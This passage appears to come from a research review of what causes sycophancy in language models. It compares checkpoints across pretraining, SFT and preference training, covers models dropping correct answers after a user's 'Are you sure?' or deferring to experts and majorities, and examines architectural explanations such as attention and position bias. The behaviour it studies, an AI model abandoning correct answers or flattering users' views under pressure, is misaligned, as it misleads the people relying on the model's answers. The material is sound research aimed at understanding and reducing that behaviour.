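| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
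| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average.

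The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training because it measures agreement from zero, and a model that ignored the user's views would still agree with them about half the time on the opinion test. If only agreement above 50% is counted, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% as much as the preference-trained model, and its base model had 53% as much. By this measure, most of the effect still appears before preference training, but DPO's contribution is not negligible.

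The largest increase after SFT came in the final stage, which uses verifiable rewards, rather than in preference training. Olmo 3's opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that stage. It isn't obvious why rewarding correct answers would increase agreement with a user's politics, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The same stage hardly changed how often Olmo 3 abandoned factual answers in Blank and colleagues' tests.

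The high SycEval scores of the base models are also hard to interpret. They could reflect a tendency to yield learned in pretraining or just unstable answers, because SycEval counts every switch from right to wrong, including those that would have happened without a rebuttal. Base models often change their answers for no reason. Huang and Cai found that at the end of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage, the model changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark from the user. SmolLM3's score was also lower after SFT than in the base model, but SFT itself raised the score from 24.5% after mid-training to 53.4%.

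### Scoring the training data

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also looks for sycophancy in the training data. The researchers took 450 questions from the opinion test and, for each one, recorded each final model's internal activity on an answer that agreed with the user and on one that didn't. The average difference between the two gives a direction, much like the one Fein and colleagues computed for hedging. Adding this direction to the model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic on 20 new prompts. Adding it had almost no effect in Olmo 3, but subtracting it reduced sycophancy.

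They then measured how strongly samples of each dataset activated this direction. Preference data scored higher than SFT data for Olmo 3, lower for Tülu 3 and about the same for SmolLM3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were SFT datasets. The researchers conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

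Exposure is a poor measure of influence here, because preference training depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, so the preferences did favour it. The direction may also represent something broader than sycophancy. High-scoring datasets contained many named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased", while low-scoring ones were drier, so a cheerful story with named characters could score highly without being sycophantic.

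### Gap, push and flip

A model can change its answer because a claim influenced it strongly or because its confidence in its original answer was low. Yao and colleagues separate these causes in 13 checkpoints from five lines of models. They put one sentence, such as "I think the answer is B", before a multiple-choice question and measure the model's probabilities for the option letters.

The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the answer that the sentence names. If $p_0$ is a probability without the sentence and $p$ a probability with it, then

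$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p_0(\text{own})}{p_0(\text{named})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \log\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{named})}$$

The push is how much the sentence reduces the gap, measured in log-odds. A flip occurs when the named answer becomes the model's first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the gap.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and a wrong answer 20%, so the log-odds favor its own answer by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. When a user names the wrong answer, the log-odds shift toward it by 1.35, and the model switches. After post-training, the same model gives its own answer 95% and the wrong one 1%, a log-odds gap of 4.55. The user's claim now shifts the log-odds by 3.00, but the model keeps its answer because a gap of 1.55 remains. Counting switched answers would make the trained model look less deferential, even though the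 user's claim moved it further.

Real models follow this pattern. Post-training made the gap between a model's first and second choices about 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the model and the questions. The released models' median probability for their chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Yao and colleagues therefore sort the questions each model knew into five groups by the size of this gap, so that they can compare models at equal gaps.

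### How base models rank sources

The sentences came from speakers including the user, a stranger and a professor who specialises in the topic. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's claim has a larger push than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They checked each comparison in five pairs of base and released models on four sets of questions, which gave 200 cases. In 196 of these cases, the comparison had the same direction before and after post-training.

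The ranking of sources therefore does not come from preference training. It reflects how forcefully a speaker makes the claim as well as the speaker's expertise. In the comparisons that concern forcefulness, which are some of the ten, a user who insists on an answer generally sways models more than a professor who just states one.

Much of the push comes from simply naming an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, produced between half and all of the push that the professor's claim did. In base models, the professor's claim added only about 1 to the push of a bare mention. It added between 2 and 4 in the released versions of Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, while in models built on Llama 3.1 the added push stayed close to that of their base model.

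Under the formula for calibrated deference, an extra push of 1 on a four-option question would be right for a professor who is correct 48% of the time. A push of 2 would be right for one who is correct 71% of the time, and a push of 4 for one who is correct 95% of the time. A specialist is probably correct more than 48% of the time, so the credit that base models add for a professor may be too small, and post-training may bring it closer to what the evidence warrants. The effect of a bare mention is harder to justify, because the question already lists every option. This effect is the clearest mistake, and it is already present in the base models.

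No sentence endorsing an option made a model favour it less, even when the speaker was nearly always wrong. Base models gave the unreliable stranger's endorsement about as much weight as a bare mention of the option. Post-training slightly reduced the weight given to unreliable speakers in every line of models, which slightly improved this part of their judgement.

### Giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues found a different pattern in conversations where the model answers and the user then replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gives no reason or alternative answer, so the test measures sycophancy without an appeal to expertise.

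Three base models could be tested this way. On MMLU, they mostly kept their answers, giving up at most 20% of them in every group of questions except the two where Qwen2.5 was least certain. The released post-trained models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. Even among their most certain answers, these models gave up between 6% and 52%. At the same gap, every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model.

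Tülu 3 yielded most after SFT and less after DPO, while Olmo 2 yielded more after SFT, again after DPO and again after the final stage. SFT alone is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and preference training can increase or reduce it.

When the user replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched to X on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Placing the same sentence before the question changed only 12 to 52% of answers. Olmo 2 changed all of its most certain answers at every stage after the base model. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception and changed only about a quarter of its own.

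Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than updating on evidence, because the response hardly depends on how certain the model was. Evidence of a fixed strength would flip uncertain answers much more often than certain ones. But very strong evidence would flip nearly all answers, so where models switch almost every time, the flip rate can't rule out that they are updating on evidence but hugely overestimating the user's reliability.

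### Experts and majorities in 56 models

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) splits flips the same way but tests 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Its cues cover authority and consensus as well as the user's own belief. Each question has two options, and the cue supports the wrong one. The study includes only questions on which the model preferred the right answer without a cue.

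An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, a random person's testimonial 46%, and a majority opinion 21%. The share was 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped when the prompt said only that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer.

A random person had more than twice the effect of a majority, which is odd because the opinion of many people should usually be at least as good evidence as the opinion of one. Unless the wording explains the difference, models are giving either individuals too much weight or majorities too little.

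Among 23 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training cut the average flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. The median gap grew by 10.75, far more than the push did. The median push from authority cues, which here include experts, testimonials and majorities, grew by 3.98. Post-trained models generally have more spread-out log-probabilities, and the growth in the push disappears after adjusting for this spread. De Marez and colleagues conclude that post-training raises models' confidence in the correct answer without making them more resistant to pressure.

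The benefit of post-training depends on model size. Above 7 billion parameters, the post-trained model was usually more robust than its base model under its most damaging cue. Below that size, the results were mixed, and when post-training reduced robustness, it often did so by a lot. A study of small models might therefore attribute a bias to post-training that post-training reduces in larger models. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

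### Base models that hardly flip

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested base and post-trained models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue. Across all the cues, four of the base models changed their answers to between 11 and 280 questions each, while their post-trained versions each changed their answers to more than 5,000. In Olmo 2, the share of known answers that changed rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

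Four of these five base models are also in Yao and colleagues' study, where post-trained models usually flipped less than their bases when the claim came before the question. Because the studies share these models, the disagreement must come from the prompts or the scoring. Only one of Gupta and colleagues' cues is a user's suggested answer. The others include irrelevant arguments, examples with wrong labels, and a fabricated earlier reply attributed to the model, which flipped about 99% of Olmo 2's answers after post-training. None mentions an expert or a majority. Models may learn mainly in post-training to follow a pattern in worked examples or stick to an earlier reply.

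Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the bias inside the base models. They gave the base model the same prompts and tested whether its internal activity could distinguish the questions on which the post-trained model flipped from those on which it kept its answer. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a user's suggested answer, the score was 0.70 with the suggestion in the prompt and 0.54 without it. For the other cues, the score was about 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. An explicit suggestion therefore affects a base model's internal activity in a way that relates to flips after post-training, even if it rarely changes the base model's answer. This is compatible with the ranking of sources that Yao and colleagues found.

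The fifth base model, Qwen2.5 7B, flipped more often than its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter some of the pretraining data and write some of it. That might explain the exception, but they didn't test it.

### How much a model yields, and on which questions

How much a model yields on average can stay the same while the questions it yields on change. Huang and Cai used their moral stories to track both through 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They measured yielding to users, not to experts or majorities.

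In most cases, yielding was present before post-training. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint, with no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints in pretraining and mid-training. Post-training then raised or lowered the average yielding rate, by a median of 11 percentage points. Starting from the same base, Olmo 3 Instruct yielded less and Olmo 3 Think yielded more.

The prediction test showed that post-training usually determines which questions a model yields on, but the contribution of SFT varies. The SFT checkpoint removed 89% of the prediction error for Olmo 3 Think but only 53% for Olmo 3 Instruct, where DPO removed most of the rest. So preference training can change which questions a model yields on even when it barely changes the average.

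Huang and Cai listed the 20% of stories on which the released Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list drawn from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% right, compared with 50% for the best list from another model with the same base and 20% for random selection. A developer who audits a model by studying other models with the same base would therefore miss many of its weak points.

### Judges and predictable writing

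Most of these experiments test how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether post-training teaches a judge to prefer predictable writing, which is the part of consensus preference that concerns familiar text. Checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B and Zephyr 7B wrote short stories, and each then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

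To measure predictability, they averaged the negative log-probability that a language model gave to each token of a story. A high average means that the story is surprising. They then fitted

$$P(\text{choose } x) = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two stories. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. If training taught judges this preference, $b$ would become more negative at later stages. These are the values when the prompt asks which story is better:

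| Judge | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | same as DPO |

Training barely increased the judges' preference for predictable writing. The two stories in a typical pair differ in surprise by about 0.4, so the change in Olmo 2's slope from base to final would shift its probability of choosing a given story by only half a percentage point. The models' own writing changed much more. Stories by the trained checkpoints were less surprising per token than those by their base models, by 7 to 9% for Olmo 2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr, as measured by a base model from the other family. Nearly all of this drop came at SFT.

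The study used only ten writing prompts, so the estimates are uncertain. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated one-sided 95% upper bounds on the shift towards predictable stories. The largest bound was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Olmo 2's base judge had a total preference of about 2.6 points, so training could have doubled that preference without the study detecting the change.

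A second problem is that each pair contained stories from different training stages. Later stories are more predictable, so a preference for less predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for earlier ones. Adjusting for training stage reversed the sign of some slopes. The researchers tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories too often made no sense.

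Post-training can introduce or strengthen some biases in judges while leaving their preference for familiar text about the same. When the prompt asked which story was more creative, Olmo 2's choices depended more on the order of the stories after post-training, and judges from both model families gave more weight to length. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

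The result comes from fiction and may not hold for factual claims, and it doesn't concern experts or stated majorities. No published study seems to have given judges from every training stage the same answer with and without an expert's endorsement.

### Why studies of Olmo 3 disagree about DPO

Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3's rate of switching under pressure from 12% to 32%. A second study, using SycEval, found that DPO raised it only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Both studies started from released Olmo 3 7B checkpoints.

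The tests measure different behaviours. In Blank and colleagues' main test, the user says the answer is wrong without suggesting another, while SycEval's rebuttals can name an answer and add an argument or a citation. Models in Blank and colleagues' tests yielded more often when a challenge named a wrong option. Models may therefore have yielded often to SycEval's stronger rebuttals even before DPO, which would leave less room for an increase.

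The two studies also chose their questions differently. Blank and colleagues used only exam questions that all of their models answered correctly, which probably favours answers the models held firmly. SycEval uses random samples of mathematics and medical questions, so a checkpoint's rate also depends on which questions it got right.

Part of the gap between the results comes from their different starting levels, since a rate of 12% can more than double and a rate of 60.5% can't. But a gap remains in log-odds, where the increase is about 1.2 in Blank and colleagues' test and 0.14 on SycEval. Huang and Cai use another baseline, the base model's response to pressure minus its response to a neutral remark. The released Olmo 3 Instruct yields less relative to that baseline, which is compatible with an increase at DPO.

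The reply format and the grading may also contribute. Blank and colleagues told the model to reply with only the answer, which left it no room to defend that answer or express doubt. GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, classified the SycEval replies, and its mistakes could make a difference between checkpoints harder to detect.

The studies agree more closely on Tülu 3. DPO made the model less likely to give up a correct answer in Blank and colleagues' tests, on SycEval, and in Yao and colleagues' conversations. But DPO also made it agree more with users' opinions. Even within one model, then, DPO's effect on sycophancy depends on which kind is measured.

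### What a comparison of checkpoints cannot show

A new training stage brings new data, a new objective and more training steps, so any of these could be responsible if a bias grows during DPO. The evidence that preference labels matter in Olmo 3 comes from an experiment in which Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, not from the rise between checkpoints. An unchanged score is just as ambiguous, because a stage can increase both the push and the gap and leave the flip rate unchanged.

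A bias that appears at SFT may still come from a reward. Developers often fine-tune on replies written by other language models, which have usually been through preference training. The new model can then copy a bias that a reward created in the other model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it can't measure this influence, so the claim in its title may hold for the preference data in these three models but not for preferences in general.

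The same problem can affect pretraining. Qwen2.5's training data included text generated by instruction-tuned models, and Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions. Such base models don't clearly show what a model learns from human writing alone. Older base models are less affected, which might be one reason nostalgebraist's results for OpenAI's models differ from newer results. But the original disagreement dates from before such data became common.

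Some behaviours are also hard to measure early in training. Yao and colleagues had to leave the Olmo 2 base model out of the conversation tests because it stopped giving letter answers. Yielding during a conversation can't be measured in a model that can't hold one, so the first training stage where it can be measured may not be the stage that causes it.

Each released model also usually comes from a single training run. The error bars in these studies mostly reflect variation between questions. A second run with the same recipe might give a different result, as happened with the bandwagon effect in Itzhak and colleagues' experiments.

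Finally, all the checkpoints in a line of models share an architecture. When K2-Horizon yields from its first available checkpoint onwards, the cause could be something it learned very early or an architecture that makes the behaviour easy to learn. Comparing its later checkpoints can't show which.

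## What the transformer architecture could contribute

*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) gives the best-known argument that the architecture itself is a cause. It treats sycophancy as one case of a wider problem with transformers, in which even irrelevant text in the prompt can influence the answer.

Their example is a question about where Sam Liccardo, then mayor of San Jose, was born. Three language models answered Saratoga after two sentences about that city and its parks, and Sunnyvale after similar sentences about Sunnyvale. Neither prompt linked the mayor to the city it described. If mentioning an irrelevant city can change an answer, a professor's wrong suggestion might do so too, even in a model that gives no extra weight to what professors say.

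### How attention weighs a prompt

Attention gives every position in the prompt a weight. The weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}$$

where the score $z_{ij}$ measures how well the content at $j$ matches a query computed at $i$. The network then adds up information from all the positions in proportion to their weights. An exponential is never zero, so even irrelevant words get some weight.

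How much weight irrelevant words get depends on the scores. Suppose one relevant word competes with 1,000 irrelevant ones, each scoring 5 points lower. Together the irrelevant words receive 87% of the weight. If they score 10 points lower, they receive only 4%. The scores are computed from learned numbers, so training can widen the gap until the model almost ignores a line, though the architecture prevents it from ignoring the line completely.

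Repetition is a more serious problem. If a claim appears $k$ times with the same attention score each time, the ratio of attention on the claim to attention on the rest of the prompt is $k$ times as high. A claim that gets 10% of the attention when stated once gets 53% when stated ten times. By Goldman's calculation, nine copies of one person's statement should add no evidence to the first. This may be the best architectural explanation for consensus preference, since a single attention step has no built-in way to distinguish ten independent witnesses from ten copies of one statement. But later layers can discount the copies, and a model can attend to a claim without treating it as true. Weston and Sukhbaatar attribute the excessive focus on repeated words partly to training.

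System 2 Attention is a remedy in which a model rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant or opinionated parts and then answers the rewritten version. Without it, Llama 2 70B Chat correctly answered 62.8% of trivia questions to which a user had added a tentative opinion, such as a wrong answer or a doubt about the right one. Rewriting the prompt raised this to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model achieved when the prompt contained no opinion, but also removed the benefit of correct suggestions.

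Weston and Sukhbaatar see this as support for their diagnosis, and it does suggest that an opinion can do harm just by being in the prompt. However, the same network did the rewriting, so a transformer can separate a user's opinion from the question. A model might learn to do this in one step with different training. The experiment covered only users' opinions and irrelevant facts, not the opinions of experts or majorities.

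### Position bias

The clearest candidate for an architectural effect is position bias, a preference for material in a particular place in the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had early LLM judges compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. For Claude v1, the figures were 23.8% and 75%.

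Some of Claude's bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A", which it must have learned. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude favoured the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. They suspected that the rest of the bias came from either the training data or the left-to-right architecture, but did not determine which.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the architecture could produce position bias. Most language models use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The table shows how much of the information at the third position of a three-word text comes from each word, if every position divides its attention equally among the positions it can use.

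| Attention layers | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first word gains influence because, after one layer, the second position already contains part of it, so attending to the second position also draws on the first word. Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers, the first word's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

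Position encoding, which gives the network information about word order, can counteract the tendency of deeper networks to favour early words. One common form subtracts $m$ points from the attention score for each step of distance, so a larger $m$ favours more recent words. With $t$ layers, the most influential word is about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. For $m = 0.5$, that is 15 positions with 10 layers and 31 with 20.

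Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each position's own information forward alongside the output of attention. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that these connections preserve the influence of the last word, so influence is high at both ends of a prompt and low in the middle. A Qwen2 network with random weights had this U shape with or without its position encoding, so the shape can arise without training. A pretrained version had the same overall shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

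Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position affects the network's final state, not how often the model answers correctly. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar theory against measured influence in 30 combinations of trained model and dataset. Accounting for the actual strength of the residual connections cut the average mismatch from 0.62 to 0.09. The fit is good, but the strengths came from the trained models, so the test can't separate architecture from training as cleanly as Chowdhury's random network does.

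An endorsement in the last line of a prompt may have a positional advantage even before the model is trained, regardless of who made the endorsement.

### Training data also shape position bias

Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position in the training data, the networks did better when it came early, and this bias grew with network depth. Accuracy was U-shaped across positions only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position. Chowdhury found a U shape in untrained networks, but it concerns each position's influence rather than accuracy, so the two results can both be right.

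Data had a larger effect in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026). A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and compares them. The researchers trained eight different networks on examples where the relevant passage was at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or equally often in each place. The direction of the bias followed the data in all eight, even though some use causal masking, others don't, and one has no position encoding.

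Training on balanced data reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. For example, when BLOOM 560M learned from passages at the beginning, its score for the worst position was 54% below its score for the best. After balanced training, the gap was 8%. Yu and colleagues found that some networks kept traces of their earlier tendencies. The study tested retrievers rather than judges, and its skewed datasets were extreme, so it shows how much data can change position bias but not what caused the bias in GPT-4.

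The U shape is also not unique to transformers. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) found it in the recall of two Mamba models, which have no attention and update a running summary as they process text. Some parts of the summary retained early words for a long time, while the rest decayed, which favoured recent words.

### Copying an option from the prompt

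Attention also makes copying easy. Suppose that "Sam Liccardo" appears in a text and "Sam" appears again later. An attention head called an induction head finds the earlier "Sam" and raises the probability that "Liccardo" comes next. This requires two layers. In the first, each position stores the word before it. In the second, the induction head finds the position whose stored word matches the current word and copies the word at that position.

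A prompt might say that a physician "thinks the answer is B" and end with "Answer:". An attention head that matches loosely on the word "answer" could then raise the probability of B regardless of who the speaker was. This might explain why merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it, and why a dog's suggestion has more than half the effect of a professor's.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. When told that a professor thought an option was *not* the answer, Qwen and Gemma became less likely to choose it, whereas simple copying would have made them more likely to. Copying also doesn't explain why a physician has more influence than a student when both name the same option.

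Transformers learn induction heads during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes a small transformer that stayed at about 50% accuracy on a matching task, then suddenly reached 99.99% as its induction heads formed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports a similar sudden change early in the training of language models. Altering the architecture changed whether and when the heads could form, and the models' ability to learn from their prompts changed with it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the prompt's length.

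The training text leads the network to copy because names and phrases recur within a document, and copying them reduces prediction error. A transformer trained on text without such repetition would have the same capacity for induction heads, but forming them would not reduce its prediction error.

### Authority inside the network

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, traced the effect of an endorser's rank through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using the same four medical ranks as Mammen and colleagues. For each question, endorsers of all four ranks backed the same wrong option in the same place in the prompt. The physician's endorsement reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, and lower ranks reduced it less. The paper gives a baseline of roughly 60%, but also says that the models had answered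 these questions correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%.

The researchers applied the network's final output step to its activity after each layer to see where the answer changed. This gives a rough estimate of the answer the network is heading towards. In early layers, the hint made almost no difference. The option the physician endorsed then overtook the correct one at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen. In Gemma, it never overtook the correct one when someone of lower rank endorsed it.

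Joswin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on prompts without a hint to read the correct option from the network's activity. When the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erased the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

"Erased" seems too strong. On questions that a model gets right, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe may have learned to read the upcoming answer rather than the correct one. It would then fail whenever the model changed its answer, even if the correct one were still stored somewhere. The hint came after the question, so causal masking prevented it from altering the network's activity at any position in the question. In one example where Gemma wrote out its reasoning, it still worked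 out the correct signs of diabetic ketoacidosis before choosing the physician's option, which contradicted them.

In another experiment, the researchers measured how the physician's hint changed the network's activity on each question, then added that difference while the network processed the prompt without the hint. This reproduced 63 to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than adding a random one. This suggests that the models have no general setting for trust in authority.

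Kumar and Chopra found the opposite in other models. They added a single "authority direction" to prompts that mentioned no source. At the most effective setting, this changed 58.8% of answers to wrong ones in OLMo 3.1 32B and 32.7% in GPT-OSS 20B. It worked in four of five model families, all but Gemma 4. The cue also differed, presenting an answer as coming from a verified source instead of a physician. All these models are transformers, so the architecture does not determine whether trust in a source takes such a general form.

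The wording of the rank may also matter. The 2026 study by Keyu Wang and others found differences of at most 4.4% between levels of expertise, but it used general skill levels such as "beginner" and paired them with subjects at random. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models respond to recognised professional roles in the relevant field. Their users also didn't claim the expertise themselves, so several differences could explain the conflicting results. If the role explanation is correct, the effect depends on knowledge about the medical profession that only training can supply.

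### Why a location is not a cause

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B make the model abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. Probes could detect this behaviour in most parts of the network, but adjusting a small group of attention heads in the middle layers changed it most effectively. These heads put unusually high weight on the user's expression of doubt. Adjusting their output reduced the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

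Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information from one position to another, so any influence of a user's words on a later reply has to pass through it, including the influence of a sound argument. The findings of Genadi and colleagues therefore don't show that attention causes sycophancy. Training determines what the architecture's attention heads respond to. The findings identify a useful place to intervene, at least for yielding to users, but they don't explain why those heads came to favour expressions of doubt.

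Finding an effect in particular layers, as Joswin and colleagues did, also doesn't show that the architecture caused it. Everything a model learns in training is stored somewhere in its network, including facts such as the capital of France. Evidence that either architecture or training contributes has to come from changing that factor. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models resisted majority opinions better than their base versions, which have the same architecture, so training changed the size of this consensus effect.

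### Susceptibility and the ranking of sources

The main objection to the architectural explanation is that an untrained network has no basis for ranking a professor above a stranger. Developers initialize the network with random numbers, drawing those for "professor" and "stranger" from the same distribution. A particular network may respond more to one word, but the difference averages out to zero over many random starts.

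*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong et al., 2026) measured chance preferences of this kind by giving random text to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One network with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same next token for 10.2% of the longest inputs. A second network, identical except for its random starting weights, favoured a different token. The architecture made a strong preference likely, but the starting weights determined which token was preferred. The effect was far weaker in a small network modelled on Llama 2. Traces of these preferences survive training, but they can't explain why models with unrelated starting weights all defer more to a physician than to a student.

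The objection also holds after training. Suppose developers swapped "professor" and "stranger" everywhere in the training data, including the preference data, and trained the same architecture again. If each word is a single token, the two are interchangeable under standard training. On average over random initial weights, the new model would give strangers' claims exactly as much weight as the old one gave professors' claims. The direction of the ranking must therefore come from the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which a model learned to favour definitions marked with one of two random strings.

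The architecture could still affect how readily a model learns such a ranking and how large the resulting bias is. To weigh two conflicting opinions by source, a network has to track who said what. A network that does this well might learn a steeper ranking from the same text, while one that copies well but tracks speakers badly might follow whichever option came last in the prompt.

### Comparisons between architectures

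Some evidence suggests that architectures differ in these abilities. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a counterpart to Olmo 3 7B that replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers. Like Mamba, these layers carry forward a fixed-size summary. The training data and methods are nearly the same as for Olmo 3.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, then compared how well the two models predict each token of the same texts. The hybrid did better on most kinds of words, but its advantage almost disappeared on long repeated phrases, which can be predicted by copying. It was also better at tracking which of two people or things had a given attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. If the same holds for sources, a hybrid might distinguish a professor's claim from a stranger's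 more reliably, but this is a guess because Li and Merrill didn't test it.

Merrill and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that varied only the architecture. They trained transformers, purely recurrent networks and several hybrids on identical data, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text and the answers to mathematics, programming and general questions.

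No published comparison of architectures trained on the same data seems to have measured authority preference or consensus preference. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid could be used for one, since Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on the same instruction examples and preference pairs as Olmo 3. Training on those pairs made Olmo 3 switch answers under pressure much more often, but nobody seems to have checked whether it had the same effect on Olmo Hybrid.

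## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts what would happen if one factor changed while the rest stayed fixed. For example, balancing the preference labels would remove the bias, whatever the architecture, if those labels alone caused it, but would not change the bias if the pretraining text alone caused it.

| Main cause | What should reduce the bias | What should make little difference | Where the bias should first appear |
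|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A different kind of network trained on the same data | A new corpus, new labels or a new objective | The base model, whatever the corpus |
| Pretraining data | A corpus whose writers trust experts and majorities only as much as they deserve | A new architecture, new labels or a new objective | The base model, with some corpora |
| Preference labels | Labels that don't favour answers with the cue | A new architecture or corpus | The reward model |
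| Optimisation objective | A lower β, or an objective that doesn't enlarge the raters' majority | A new architecture or corpus | The trained assistant, with the reward model unchanged |

These are idealized cases in which one factor causes nearly all of the bias. The architecture row also needs a qualification, because an architecture could make a model more susceptible to every source, but only data can teach it to rank a professor above a stranger. Experiments therefore need to measure the model's response to both the professor and the stranger.

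### The full experiment

The most informative experiment would train small models from scratch and cross all four factors, with two versions of each:

- Architecture: a transformer, or a state-space model such as Mamba, with the same tokenizer and about the same number of parameters.
- Corpus: problems with checkable answers, discussed by people who quote a professor. The professor is right 80% of the time in both corpora. Writers accept the professor's answer 80% of the time in one corpus and 95% in the other.
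- Preference labels: labels that lean towards answers quoting the professor, or labels under which such answers win and lose equally often.
- Objective: ordinary reward training at β = 5, or the version with a bonus for variety, which reproduces the raters' proportions.

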